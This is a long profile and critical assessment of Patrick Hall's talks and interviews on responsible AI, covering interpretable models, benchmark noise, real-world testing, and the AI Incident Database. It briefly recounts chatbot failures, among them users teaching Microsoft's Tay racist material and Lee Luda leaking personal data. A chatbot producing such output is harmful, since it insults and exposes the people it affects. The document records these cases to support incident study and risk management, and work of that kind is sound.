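# Patrick Hall's interviews, podcasts and conference talks on responsible AI

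## Patrick Hall's career and his public talks

Patrick Hall is a data scientist who teaches at the George Washington University School of Business in Washington, DC, and advises companies on the risks of artificial intelligence. Since the mid-2010s he has given much the same advice to programmers, bankers, lawyers and officials. He tells them to build models that a person can follow, and to judge those models by what they do to customers and the public, not by their scores on stored test data. He also tells them to find out how similar systems have failed, and to make one named person accountable when something goes wrong. Hall presents little of this as his own invention. Most of it comes from statistics, banking and aviation, and he regularly complains that people who build AI have excused themselves from rules that other trades accepted long ago.

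His subject for most of that time has been machine learning. A machine learning model is a formula that a computer fits to past cases. For example, software can take the records of thousands of old loans and adjust the formula's internal numbers until its output matches who repaid and who defaulted. A bank then applies the formula to new applicants. Nobody writes the rules by hand, and the rules in a large model are hard to read, so practitioners call it a black box. "Machine learning learns about data," as Hall put it in Pondering AI's *Keeping Science in Data Science with Patrick Hall*, and it learns about people only so far as the data represent them accurately.

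### From software vendor to law firm to classroom

Hall's *Curriculum vitae* lists a mathematics degree from the University of North Carolina, doctoral study in computational chemistry at the University of Illinois and, in 2012, a master's degree in analytics from North Carolina State University. That year he joined SAS Institute, a North Carolina company that has sold statistical software for decades. He worked there until 2016, mostly on its machine learning product, Enterprise Miner, and on the problems of the large firms that bought it. He later told Practical AI, a podcast for people who build AI systems, that the job was formative. SAS was not part of the excitement over machine learning but earned more from the technology than almost anyone, and Hall left convinced that a right way to do the work had already existed for decades.

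In 2016 he moved to H2O.ai, a Silicon Valley company whose Driverless AI product builds models automatically. Automation makes the black-box problem worse, because none of the customer's own staff designed the model. Hall led the work on features that explain such models, look for errors in them and test them for discrimination. By his own account, the product brought in more than $50 million in revenue and venture funding. He also led technical sales of these tools to American financial firms, which had legal duties that most technology companies did not. For example, a US lender that turns down an applicant has to give reasons, and a low score from a model does not count as one.

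Hall was struck there by how few people outside lending and employment knew that the law applied to their models, he said on Pondering AI. Andrew Burt, a lawyer who had worked for the FBI's cyber division and then for the data company Immuta, had seen the same problem as the attorney who came to a project at its very last stage and had to stop it. The two founded BNH.AI, a small law firm focused on AI and data analytics. Hall's CV puts him there from 2019, but Burt told Practical AI that the firm opened at the end of March 2020. They chose Washington because, Burt said at the time, it was the only place in the country where lawyers and non-lawyers could run a law firm together. Hall ran the technical side, which audited models, tested them for bias, attacked them to find weaknesses and worked out how lenders could explain refusals.

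The partners had expected to do preventive work, but their first callers were companies already in trouble, including a Fortune 100 firm whose board had become deeply involved. Hall's view of the problem was also shifting. When asked on Practical AI in 2020, he said that decisions nobody could reverse were a bigger problem than unreadable models. He cited the COMPAS tool, which American courts use to score defendants, and the algorithm that adjusted British students' exam grades that summer. In both cases, he thought the operators seemed to understand their algorithm well enough, but the people affected had no way to appeal. His answer was notable because he had just spent three years working on explanation software, though it also suited his firm, which sold advice on process.

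Hall left the firm, which is now called Luminos.Law according to TechTarget's *Patrick Hall*, in 2023. That year he set up a consultancy, HallResearch.ai, and joined the teaching faculty at George Washington, where he had taught part-time since 2015 and as visiting faculty since 2020. In Pondering AI's *Regulatory Progress & Pitfalls w/ Patrick Hall*, from autumn 2023, he said one reason he turned to teaching was that only education would stop the public from blindly trusting AI systems. He expected this to be slow, because a classroom holds 50 people. The GW School of Business' page *Patrick Hall* lists him as a teaching assistant professor of decision sciences and the school's Chief AI Officer. The second title does not appear in his CV of mid-2025, so the appointment is probably more recent. In 2026, the master's program in business analytics gave him its outstanding faculty award for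 the fourth time.

Two unpaid or grant-funded roles matter as much to Hall's talks as his jobs do. One is with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce that works on measurement and publishes technical guidance. NIST drafts this guidance with comments from other agencies, companies and private citizens, and cannot punish anyone for ignoring it. In January 2023, it released its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations of any size or sector. Hall has done research in support of the framework, co-wrote a 2022 NIST publication on bias in AI, and received a Commerce Department Gold Medal in 2025. In The AI Fundamentalists' *Exploring the NIST AI Risk Management Framework (RMF) with Patrick Hall*, he described himself as a grantee, not a government official, and said he does not represent the agency.

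His other role is at the AI Incident Database, whose board he joined in 2021 and now leads as president. The database is a public, searchable collection of reports about AI systems that caused or nearly caused harm. It groups reports of the same event under one numbered incident, and the events range from a chess robot breaking someone's finger to extortion and suicide. In Fiddler AI's *Legal Frontiers of AI with Patrick Hall*, a spring 2023 conversation, he said there were thousands of reports covering more than 500 failures, but noted that he did not have exact numbers. He hopes designers will consult the database to avoid repeating known mistakes.

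### What he has talked about, and to whom

In his earliest listed talks, from 2014 on, Hall spoke as a software company's expert. They include an overview of Enterprise Miner, a session on making programming languages work together, and a "survival guide" to machine learning at the Strata + Hadoop World conference in 2016. The theme that made his name first appears in 2017, when he gave a talk called "Interpretable AI: Not Just For Regulators!" at an AI conference in New York run by the technical publisher O'Reilly. Banks needed interpretable models because regulators asked questions about them, and Hall, as the title suggests, wanted everyone else to want them too.

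Much of what followed was hands-on teaching. On September 11, 2018, he and two H2O.ai colleagues gave a half-day tutorial at Strata in New York on explaining, testing and visualizing complex models with open-source tools, according to O'Reilly's *Patrick Hall* (2018). He taught another at Strata in 2019. By then his titles reflected doubts about explanation. Explaining a bad model does not fix it, and the tools Hall had helped to build could make one look respectable. At KDD, a leading data mining conference, he proposed guidelines for the *responsible* use of explainable machine learning, and at the main American statistics meeting he talked about debugging, the systematic search for a model's errors.

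At BNH.AI, Hall began speaking to different audiences and turned to the question of what to do when AI fails. His CV lists five versions of a talk called "What to Do When AI Fails" from 2020 and 2021. In *What to Do When AI Fails with Andrew Burt and Patrick Hall*, an hour-long O'Reilly session, Hall and Burt (2021) started from the premise that AI fails, as ordinary software does. The handout was the firm's checklist for responding to such failures. Hall also spoke to risk managers in Frankfurt, on a ZDNet podcast about whether AI systems comply with the law, and on a panel about hiring software at DEF CON, the hackers' convention. He continued to speak about his earlier subject, explainability, which he discussed in relation to credit decisions on a podcast from FinRegLab, a research group that studies financial technology and regulation.

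Hall's public work gradually shifted toward NIST. He spoke at one of its workshops on explainable AI in 2021 and chaired a session on the governance part of the draft framework in 2022. In 2023 he taught a tutorial on using the finished document at FAccT, the main academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing. Meanwhile, ChatGPT had turned audiences' interest to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. Hall gave a talk on "de-risking" it at a 2023 conference of the software company Databricks, and he discussed magical thinking on the Humans of AI podcast in 2024. Reporters also began to call him about chatbot failures, as NPR did in July 2025 after Elon Musk's Grok started calling itself "MechaHitler".

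His most recent talks are about measurement and organizations. At TRAILSCon 2025, held at George Washington University, he discussed the obstacles companies face in adopting the NIST framework. He also gave a guest lecture called "Poor Measurement in AI" for the engineering professor Missy Cummings at George Mason University. A speaker page from INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, lists a talk called "Measuring AI Performance and Risk in the Real World". The page mentions his Gold Medal, so the talk cannot be earlier than 2025. In it he proposes combining the usual benchmark scores with deliberate attacks, user feedback and incident reviews, and reporting the result with error bars. His focus has shifted since 2017 from whether anyone can understand a model to whether anyone has checked what it does, a harder question that an interpretable model only partly answers.

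### Four long conversations

Titles and abstracts show what Hall focused on. He explains his reasoning better in four long interviews, where he had time to give examples and also lost his temper.

The earliest appearance is the Practical AI episode, which Changelog's *Andrew Burt* page dates to September 14, 2020. Hall appeared with Burt when the firm was about five months old. They discussed what to do after an AI system goes wrong with the hosts, two practitioners named Daniel Whitenack, of the nonprofit SIL International, and Chris Benson, of Lockheed Martin. Hall was angriest about his own profession. He said he was tired of people who earned $200,000 to $300,000 a year telling him they couldn't think how their systems might fail, when aviation had been studying its crashes all along.

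Hall talked to Kimberly Nevala, an adviser at SAS and a former colleague, on Pondering AI. They recorded the episode in June 2022, just after a Google engineer had declared that a chatbot was conscious, and it came out on July 20. Hall used the engineer's claim to ask what would count as scientific evidence for it, or for any claim about what a model does. He closed by ranking safety first, legality second, performance in the real world third, and performance in the lab fourth. The second Pondering AI interview, from the week of the British government's AI safety summit in 2023, is shorter and more political.

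The conversation with Fiddler AI, which sells tools for monitoring and explaining models, covers the widest range of topics. On April 27, 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, Hall appeared before a live audience on Fiddler AI's *AI Explained* (2023). Mary Reagan, a product manager at the company, interviewed him, and listeners asked about privacy, ethics and the open letter that had called for a pause in AI development. The conversation also contains Hall's fullest account of who inside a company should be accountable for AI risk. AI Explained released the recording as a podcast only on December 21, when its figures and judgments were eight months old.

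The AI Fundamentalists episode is undated but can be dated to July 2024, because a host mentions as the previous day's news that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating AI-based pricing, an inquiry the commission announced that month. Hall spoke mainly about NIST and about the "sinking feeling" of having finished a book, *Machine Learning for High-Risk Applications*, in April 2023, just as attention turned to generative AI. He thought the book's argument, which was about outcomes, still held, but he did not know whether anyone would listen.

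None of these hosts pressed Hall hard. Nevala works for a company that sells analytics, Reagan works for one that sells explanation tools, and *The AI Fundamentalists Podcast* is produced by Monitaur, an AI governance firm whose co-founder, Andrew Clark, is one of the hosts. The hosts mostly agreed with Hall and said so, so serious objections to his views have to come from elsewhere. The last of the four interviews is from mid-2024, so when Hall says in them what language models cannot do, he is describing the systems of 2024 or earlier.

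### What he has to gain

Hall told The AI Fundamentalists that almost everyone who offers guidance on responsible AI also wants to sell it. He was praising NIST, which has no profit motive, but the point applies to him too. He sold explanation software at H2O.ai, then audits and advice at BNH.AI, and he still sells audits and advice through HallResearch.ai. According to UNC Charlotte's *Patrick Hall*, he also works with advisory firms in fair lending and AI risk. He has a book on sale, and grant money supports his research on the NIST framework, which he recommends to nearly every audience.

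A company that takes Hall's advice will need more auditors, testing and risk managers, and he works in the field that supplies them. He was open about this in the same interview, saying that the coming widespread misuse of generative AI was "almost sort of good news" for risk management because there would be so much work to do. But a model that a bank's own staff can read needs less explanation software and perhaps fewer outside experts, and Hall has recommended such models since he was selling that software.

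## Interpretable models, real-world tests and the limits of generative AI

Hall recommends that banks use interpretable models, such as short decision trees, which let staff trace how the inputs lead to the output. A bank can instead build a black box and run a separate program to estimate which inputs mattered. This estimate is called a post-hoc explanation. Hall worked on software for such explanations at H2O.ai, and his experiments from that time show how they can go wrong.

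### Reading a model or explaining it afterwards

Hall taught both approaches in his tutorials at Strata. In *Practical techniques for interpreting machine learning models*, Hall, Wadhwa and Chan (2018) had students predict which credit card customers would default. In one exercise, the students combined many small decision trees but forced the combined model to obey simple rules, such as that predicted risk can never fall when a customer misses more payments. A bank can check a rule like that and defend it to a regulator. In another exercise, they left the model unrestricted and then fitted one small tree to its outputs as a rough flowchart of how it worked. Hall (2019) repeated most of this program in *Practical techniques for interpretable machine learning*, including a warning that nearly all explanation techniques are approximate. Afterwards he posted a link to a paper in which the computer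 scientist Cynthia Rudin asks people to stop explaining black boxes for high-stakes decisions.

An approximate explanation can be badly wrong. Hall (2018) showed this in *On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning* with made-up data, in which he knew that four inputs determined the outcome and eight were noise. He trained a black box on the data and explained single predictions with LIME, a popular technique that fits a simple linear model to the black box's outputs around one case. For a case in the middle of the range, the black box gave a score of 0.30, while LIME's linear model gave 0.47. For a high-scoring case, LIME put the most weight on a noise input. Hall could not tell from this alone whether LIME was wrong or the black box had learned from noise, and a loan officer would have the same problem without even knowing which inputs were noise.

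A good explanation does not make a model trustworthy. Hall, Gill and Schmidt (2019), in *Proposed Guidelines for the Responsible Use of Explainable Machine Learning*, describe a credit model that relied far too heavily on whether customers had paid their latest bill and often failed to predict defaults by people who had just paid on time. The explanation was good, but it showed that nobody should use the model. The paper also notes that financial firms trusted neural networks to detect fraud for years before anyone could explain them, because they performed well. Hall and his co-authors recommend highly interpretable models for life-altering or high-value decisions, much as Rudin does. They keep post-hoc techniques as a supplement, for example to rank the reasons for one customer's score.

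### Whether black boxes predict better

Hall claims that interpretable models score about as well as black boxes on tabular data, meaning data in rows and columns such as loan records. He also says that leaderboard leads are often so small that they are only noise. If he is right, the usual objection that interpretable models are less accurate is no reason to choose a black box for this kind of data, and a company may as well use the model its staff can check. He makes an exception for language and images, and said on the Pondering AI podcast that a transparent model may not be possible there.

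Hall told The AI Fundamentalists that he opens job interviews for data scientists by asking what variance is, and that 80% of candidates cannot answer. Variance matters because many leaderboards rank models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case, such as a customer who defaulted, above a random negative one. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect model.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that two models score 0.840 and 0.843 on the same 1,000 defaulters and 1,000 reliable customers. With that many cases, each score has a standard error of about 0.009, so a different sample of customers could easily move it by that much. Part of this error cancels out when we compare the models, because a sample with more difficult customers lowers both scores. If the two scores have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the gap is √(0.009² + 0.009² − 2 × 0.9 × 0.009 × 0.009),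 or about 0.004. The gap of 0.003 is smaller than its standard error, so we cannot tell from this test which model is better.

It also does not show that they are equally good. With about seven times as many customers, a gap of 0.003 would be twice its standard error. A large lender has far more customers than that, so it would have to decide whether a gap of 0.003 matters.

Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, used survey answers from 442,067 Americans to identify people who had had a heart attack. Before looking at the results, they decided to treat any difference in AUC below 0.005 as unimportant. Their interpretable model was an explainable boosting machine, which *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes as a sum of separate contributions from the inputs,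 so anyone can plot how age, for example, raises or lowers the risk. The boosting machine had an AUC of 0.8430, compared with 0.8440 for the best black box, and none of the nine other models beat it by more than 0.005.

That result comes from one dataset. On larger collections, the result depends on how researchers compare the models. In *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026), the explainable boosting machine had the highest average AUC over 40 datasets, at 0.9188, while LightGBM, a popular black-box model made of many decision trees, had 0.9174. But 16 of the datasets were synthetic, and the paper's averages imply that LightGBM was ahead by about 0.001 on the other 24.

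*TabArena* (2025) is less favorable to Hall. It ranks methods by Elo, the rating system from chess, with each dataset as a match. LightGBM reached 1,532 points and the explainable boosting machine 1,292, with margins of error below 30 points, so noise does not explain the gap. By October 2026 the best black boxes had moved further ahead. Most were tabular foundation models, neural networks that train on a huge number of tables and can then make predictions from a new one without further training. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists 99 methods on the TabArena ranking. Its own foundation model has 1,676 points, LightGBM 1,411 and the explainable boosting machine 1,254. At those ratings, LightGBM would beat the explainable boosting machine on about seven datasets in ten, and the foundation model would beat it on about nine in ten.

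Elo, though, counts a win by 0.0005 the same as a win by a large margin. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report on the company's own foundation model, mentions two datasets where AUC already exceeds 0.997 and the remaining differences are tiny.

The choice of interpretable model also matters a great deal. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. On one dataset, the black box XGBoost scored 0.815 and logistic regression, one of the simplest interpretable models, scored 0.782. On another, XGBoost scored 0.974 and logistic regression only 0.358, but a decision tree, which is also interpretable, reached 0.932. A team that gives up after trying one simple model may therefore miss a much better one. Trying several takes time, however. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216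 datasets and found that those designed to produce the sparsest models took much longer to train.

In July 2024 Hall was running his own test, a rerun of the technology company Yandex's TabReD benchmark with interpretable models added. *TabReD* (2024) uses industrial data and tests models on later records than those they were trained on, as a company would. Hall expected the interpretable models to "fall right under" the best black boxes and promised to share the results. It is unclear whether he did. His point about noise holds on this benchmark, where a lead in the fourth decimal place means little. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) gives standard deviations in AUC of 0.0002 to 0.0005 for XGBoost and up to 0.0065 for a neural network called TabR.

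Hall also said "just as well" in that interview, but "right under" was a better guess. Black boxes perform better more often on tabular data, and the best of them have improved since he spoke. The loss from using a good interpretable model may still be too small to matter to a particular lender or hospital, but each has to measure it on its own data.

### Testing what a model does

Bin Tareaf and colleagues also found a problem with earlier studies of the same survey, which had reported AUCs near 0.89. The models in those studies used two answers that often result from heart disease: an earlier diagnosis of angina or coronary disease, and a chest scan. A model that relies on these answers is not much use for screening, because it identifies people who have already seen a cardiologist. Removing them lowered the AUC of all ten models by about 0.05, more than ten times the difference between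 the best and the worst model.

Statisticians would say that the earlier models lacked construct validity, because they did not measure what they were supposed to measure. Hall thinks that much of commercial AI has this problem. On Pondering AI he gave the example of software marketed as able to predict from a phone game whether someone will be a good employee. He also said that a literature review for NIST had found emotion recognition from faces to be mostly pseudoscience, since expressions vary so much between cultures and even in one person over a day. He blames such products on the McNamara fallacy, which he describes as the belief that decisions based on data and automation are better than other decisions, whatever the evidence. The fallacy is named after Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary who relied heavily on statistics in the Vietnam War.

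Hall recommends the ordinary scientific method instead. Data scientists should first write down a hypothesis about the model's effect in the real world and not change it to improve the results. They should then use a transparent model, so that people can judge whether the reasons for its predictions make sense. Finally, they should run an A/B test, which gives the new system to a randomly chosen group and compares that group's outcomes with those of people who did not get it. Hall said that most data scientists do none of this, and instead feed whatever data they have into a black-box model and test it on another sample of the same data.

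An A/B test works just as well on a black box as on a transparent model, because it measures only results. Transparency helps before the test, when somebody may notice that the model relies on a silly reason, and after a failure, when somebody has to find the cause. But it doesn't guarantee that a model is sound. The interpretable model in the heart study gained as much from the two misleading answers as the black boxes did.

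Hall ranks safety first, followed by legality, real-world performance and finally laboratory performance, which is the score on test data. He separates safety from legality because a company can hurt people without breaking the law. His example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018, for which only the safety driver, not the company, was held criminally liable.

On Practical AI, Hall explained how to look for faults before anyone is hurt. He said a team should start with ordinary software tests, and he could not understand why data scientists skipped them. Then it should change the inputs slightly to see where the output jumps (sensitivity analysis) and study the cases the model gets wrong (residual analysis). Hall and his co-authors used residual analysis to discover that the credit model gave too much weight to the latest bill. The team should also attack the system as a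 hacker would, test it for discrimination, and compare it with a simple model that people already trust.

Interpretable models need these tests too. Hall and colleagues checked a credit model that followed the kind of rules he taught at Strata. Women received favorable results at 89% of the rate for men, above the 80% threshold below which American regulators see a warning sign. But among customers the model rated as safe, women defaulted only 79% as often as men, which suggests its standard for men was too loose. In the heart study, a single cutoff caught 89% of men's heart attacks and 75% of women's. The researchers nearly closed the gap by editing the interpretable model, but separate cutoffs for men and women worked about as well, even on a black-box model.

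### "Right about 20% of the time"

Hall is especially doubtful about predicting people's lives. He told Pondering AI that, for social outcomes, papers in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* recommend averaging two variables, and that users should "expect to be right about 20% of the time". He did not name a paper, but the best match is probably *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik et al., 2020), in which 160 teams used thousands of variables to predict six outcomes for American families. The best entries explained about 20% of the variance in two of the outcomes, school grades and material hardship, and about 5% in the other four. A model with four variables did almost as well.

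If this is Hall's source, he has confused explained variance with accuracy. A model that explains 20% of the variance has squared errors 20% smaller than if it had guessed the average for everyone. When a yes-or-no outcome splits evenly, such a model can be right about 72% of the time. A model that was right only 20% of the time would do worse than a coin toss, and reversing its answers would make it right 80% of the time. Hall's practical point still holds, because the complicated models in that study hardly beat the simple one.

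### Whether generative AI can make decisions

Hall's objection to using generative AI for decisions starts with how it is trained. A credit model learns to make one decision, whether a customer is likely to repay, while a language model learns to predict the next word. He told Fiddler AI in 2023 that if someone asks ChatGPT for a stock tip, it produces the most likely response to the words in the question, which is "not an adequate mechanism for decision making". Because the response still sounds good and companies present chatbots as if they were people, he expects users to rely on them too much.

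People can also rely too much on machines that do not seem human. Hall's best example, taken from reporting in *The New Yorker*, is police officers who trusted a face recognition match and arrested people 30 years older than the person in the picture. This supports his worry about over-reliance, but it suggests that making chatbots less human-like would not be enough to prevent it.

He made the broader claim to The AI Fundamentalists in 2024 that current systems memorize and calculate but do not reason or judge, and cannot take account of the real world. His example was navigation apps that directed California drivers towards wildfires because the roads there had no traffic. He did not think anyone was hurt. The example is weak evidence about reasoning. The apps searched for quick routes and, by his account, had no information about the fires. A clever person with only the same traffic map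 would have made the same mistake.

The claim about reasoning was refuted in October 2026, when OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* presents the proof, along with a version in the proof-checking language Lean. The result also settles Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. The models could not have memorized a proof that nobody had found. Hall could still call the work calculation, but the word would then cover much of what mathematicians do, and managers could no longer use it to identify what AI is unable to do. The wildfire problem is different because, while a computer can check every step of a proof, an app with no information about fires can't learn of one by reasoning.

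Medical diagnosis is closer to the decisions Hall had in mind. In 2024 he said that the promise of AI doctors would not come true with that generation of technology. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* reported a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* it was right 83% of the time, against 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases the figures were 80% and 47%. Choosing the next test is a decision, so these results show that training on text does not prevent a system from making good decisions. But the study involved no real patients, so by Hall's ranking this is still laboratory performance. A hospital would need to know what happens when patients leave things out, or when a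 tired doctor accepts a wrong answer.

A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening comes much closer to the field test Hall asks for. Gommers and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their scans read either by radiologists using AI or by two radiologists without it. The radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, against 73.8% for those without it, with no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but that difference could have been due to chance. The AI analyzed images, for which Hall accepts that a transparent model may be impossible, and it helped doctors instead of replacing them, as he recommended in 2022.

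The trial shows that a hospital can get good evidence about an AI system by measuring what happens to patients, even if nobody can follow how the system analyzes a scan. The system was not generative, so the trial is not evidence that chatbots are safe to use in clinics. A lender that wanted to replace its credit model with a chatbot would need its own trial, and it would still have to tell applicants why it had refused them.

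## Why Hall argues from AI incidents rather than ethics or future catastrophe

A hospital or a lender that runs a trial learns about one system. Hall also wants companies to study systems that have already failed elsewhere, and he thinks those failures persuade managers better than appeals to ethics do.

Hall told Fiddler AI in 2023 that he had found efforts at responsible AI got stuck on disagreements about values such as fairness and privacy. Well-educated people in technology tend to believe they have good ideas about these values, but inside a large company their ideas conflict with other people's equally reasonable ones. When engineers turn those ideas into formulas, the formulas may contradict each other. He thinks incidents avoid the problem because it is "not really debatable" whether a company lost money or a person got hurt. Colleagues who cannot agree on what fairness means can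 still agree that they don't want to look stupid, injure anyone or cost the company money. In *Contemporary Machine Learning Risk Management*, the first chapter of his 2023 O'Reilly book, Hall and his co-authors call incidents an "apolitical motivator".

### Whether people agree about harm

This is sensible advice for getting a project moving, but political disagreements return as soon as somebody has to decide what counts as an incident. A pedestrian's death clearly counts, but discrimination, which Hall has described as probably the largest category, is harder to judge.

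Suppose a lender's model scores 500,000 men and 500,000 women, and approves 60% of the men and 45% of the women. If fairness means equal approval rates, the model wrongly refused 75,000 women. But if differences in income and debt explain ten points of the gap, and fairness means treating people with similar finances alike, the number falls to 25,000. The lender has to choose a definition of fairness before it can say whether it had an incident or how large it was, and Hall hoped to avoid arguing about that choice.

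Hall and Burt's *Practical AI* interview used the Apple Card as an example. In 2019 customers complained on Twitter that the card's issuer, Goldman Sachs, gave wives lower credit limits than their husbands. New York's financial regulator investigated and reported in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination. The complaints embarrassed Apple and Goldman Sachs whether or not they were accurate, so the case supports Hall's point about motivation, but an engineer can't learn from it what to change.

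People can also agree about the harm but disagree about the cause. One entry in the AI Incident Database concerns a patient who had a stroke during sinus surgery in 2023, allegedly in part because of an AI-enabled navigation system. A stroke is clearly a harm, but showing whether the software contributed requires expert evidence. In its report on discussions in Athens, the policy group The Future Society (2026) found definitions of AI incidents "inconsistent and unclear".

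Hall's own categories of AI incidents draw a good deal on ethics. By September 2020 he had spent almost two years collecting one or two failures a week, and he told Practical AI that most fell into four groups: discrimination, privacy violations, poor security, and decisions that the affected person cannot appeal. Three of the four depend on what people are entitled to. His book instead sorts incidents by cause, into system failures, attacks on the system, and abuse of it by people with bad intentions. These categories are more neutral, though one incident can belong to more than one of them.

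Another weakness of relying on fear of embarrassment is that it works only when the public finds out. If a model rejects an applicant for a bad reason and the applicant never learns the reason, the company faces no embarrassment. For harms like that, a company needs either a law or someone on staff who cares about fairness for its own sake.

### Tay, Lee Luda and air crashes

The database is meant to help designers avoid known failures, which Hall considers its more important purpose, and to deter companies from risky launches. A company may hesitate if it expects the result to appear in a public record.

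Hall's main example of a repeated failure begins with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Tay learned from the messages people sent it, and users quickly worked out that they could teach it racist and sexual material. Microsoft had prepared safe answers on some sensitive subjects, but it had to shut Tay down after 16 hours and 96,000 tweets. In January 2021 the South Korean company Scatter Lab withdrew its chatbot, Lee Luda, after it insulted various groups of people. Hall called this a "near exact repeat" and pointed out that both companies had presented their chatbots as young women, with similar cartoon portraits.

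Lee Luda resembles Tay less than Hall suggests. Lee Luda also gave out people's personal information, apparently because Scatter Lab had failed to remove it from the training data, and Tay's history contained no warning about that. The database couldn't have helped much either, because it opened to the public only in November 2020, when Lee Luda was close to release. Scatter Lab hardly needed a database to hear about Tay, one of the most famous failures in the field. If that much publicity did not prevent a repeat, an entry in a database will not do so unless someone at the company has the job of checking it and the power to delay a launch.

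The AI Incident Database's staff seem to have reached a similar view. Its founder, Sean McGregor, wrote in a June 2026 post for the database that work on safety data was probably at an impasse unless companies brought their legal and engineering departments closer together. Hall and Burt had founded their firm on much the same idea. In August, McGregor and two colleagues published a case study on matching past incidents to the uses a company is planning, so that the company's staff would not have to search for them.

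Hall admits that his favorite comparison, with the study of air crashes, is inexact, because far more people can build a model than an airplane, and a crash does its damage at once. A more serious difference is that crash investigators can examine the wreckage and flight recorders, and the law requires airlines to report accidents, while the database's editors mostly have news stories. One of the guests on Practical AI, probably Burt, compared AI in 2020 to computer security before American states made companies disclose data breaches, when plenty was going wrong but nobody had a reason to share it. The Future Society's report still lists disclosure as a difficult problem.

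### The checklist for AI failures

Burt had trained at the FBI to handle cyber incidents. The standard method has six stages, usually given as preparation, identification, containment, eradication, recovery and lessons learned. He and Hall compared it with their first clients' problems and found that a company could complete every stage without noticing anything wrong with its AI.

An example from the interview, again probably Burt's, shows how. A company uses a credit model on a million people, and 20% of the decisions are discriminatory, which wrongs 200,000 people. The security team then checks, as usual, whether the model is available, whether anyone has tampered with it or broken into confidential data, and whether the company is using the data as its privacy policy allows. The team finds no problem because these checks are designed to find a breakdown, an intruder or a misuse of data,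 and the model is working exactly as its developers built it.

Banks also have model risk management teams, which test whether a model is sound and would be more likely to catch this problem. But Hall said these teams typically ignored security and privacy, and sometimes discrimination too. Security teams did not yet deal with attacks specific to machine learning, such as the poisoning of Tay. A company could therefore have both kinds of team and still have nobody responsible for some of its worst failures. Hall and Burt wrote their checklist to cover these gaps.

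Much of the advice is that a company should decide early which harms it wants to avoid, how it will detect them and who can take a model out of service. Hall later observed that taking a model out of service is harder than it sounds, because the manager with the authority to switch it off may be on a different continent from the engineer who knows how. Record-keeping also matters. One of the podcast's hosts said that many teams save each new version of a model over the old one. A lender that does this may not be able to tell which version scored which customer, and so may never find the 200,000 people it owes a new decision.

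The gap the two men described is now a familiar idea. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) advises clients that a strong cyber response is an important foundation, but that relying on it too heavily "may backfire". Kumakaw's *Expect the unexpected*, a presentation from Google's trust and safety staff, separates security incidents from AI incidents, which concern a model's output and logic. Having a plan doesn't guarantee the ability to carry it out, though, and The Future Society found that the capacity to respond often existed only on paper.

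### Why the counts do not measure danger

In April 2023, Fiddler AI's host suggested that the rate of incidents had doubled since the release of ChatGPT. Hall said this was "roughly true" and that most of the new cases involved generative AI or self-driving cars. In *Risk Management for LLMs*, a talk from late 2023, he said the database had held about 250 incidents the year before and had since more than doubled. This is a much stronger claim, because for the total to double in a year, the editors must have added as many incidents in that year as in all the years before it.

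The total has kept growing, and by November 11, 2026, the home page of the AI Incident Database showed incident numbers as high as 1814. *AI Incident Roundup*, a regular summary by the database's lead editor, covers 101 new incident numbers for August to October 2025 (Atherton, 2025). The next two quarters brought 108 and 109. The roundup for May to July 2026 reports 148 (Atherton, 2026), and the home page implies nearly 200 more by early November. The quarterly figure has almost doubled in a year.

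The count depends heavily on how hard the editors work and where they look, so it doesn't show that AI has become twice as dangerous. Atherton alone has contributed 902 new incidents, while the next most active named contributor has 93. In spring 2026, after noticing reports of faked election videos in Kosovo, he searched the local press for older cases. As a result, at least 15 of that quarter's 148 incidents came from Kosovo. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. Some of the incidents counted as new also happened years ago.

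Even a complete list of incidents would not give an incident rate, because that also requires a measure of how much AI is used. Suppose a chatbot causes 100 incidents in 10 million conversations one year and 200 in 100 million the next. The count has doubled, but the rate has fallen from ten per million to two. Aviation authorities can divide accidents by flights or hours flown, but the database has no equivalent figure for AI. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) attributes the surge in incidents to wider use.

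Totals also depend on the method. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, processes news automatically and lists about 17,600 AI incidents and hazards, almost ten times as many as Hall's database. One entry is a speech in which China's security minister warned about AI. The OECD also notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but that share doesn't measure the rate of harm either, because journalists may be writing more about AI.

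None of this weakens the database's main purpose of helping designers avoid repeating failures, because a single well-documented case may be enough to show that a failure can happen and how it came about. Li (2025) used 499 public incidents this way to classify the harms of generative AI and how they arise. Hall also wants to use past failures to decide which risks deserve the most money, but the counts are much less useful for that.

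### Ethics departments and "Skynet"

Hall told Fiddler AI that he was "bleak" about AI ethics in business, though he hoped it would do well in universities. He said companies had "accidentally hired people with ethics", found that they got in the way of products, and got rid of them. He was probably thinking of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's ethical AI team until their jobs ended in 2020 and 2021. He said the remaining groups worked on subjects that would never inconvenience their employers, such as the feelings of language models or a "fake Terminator apocalypse".

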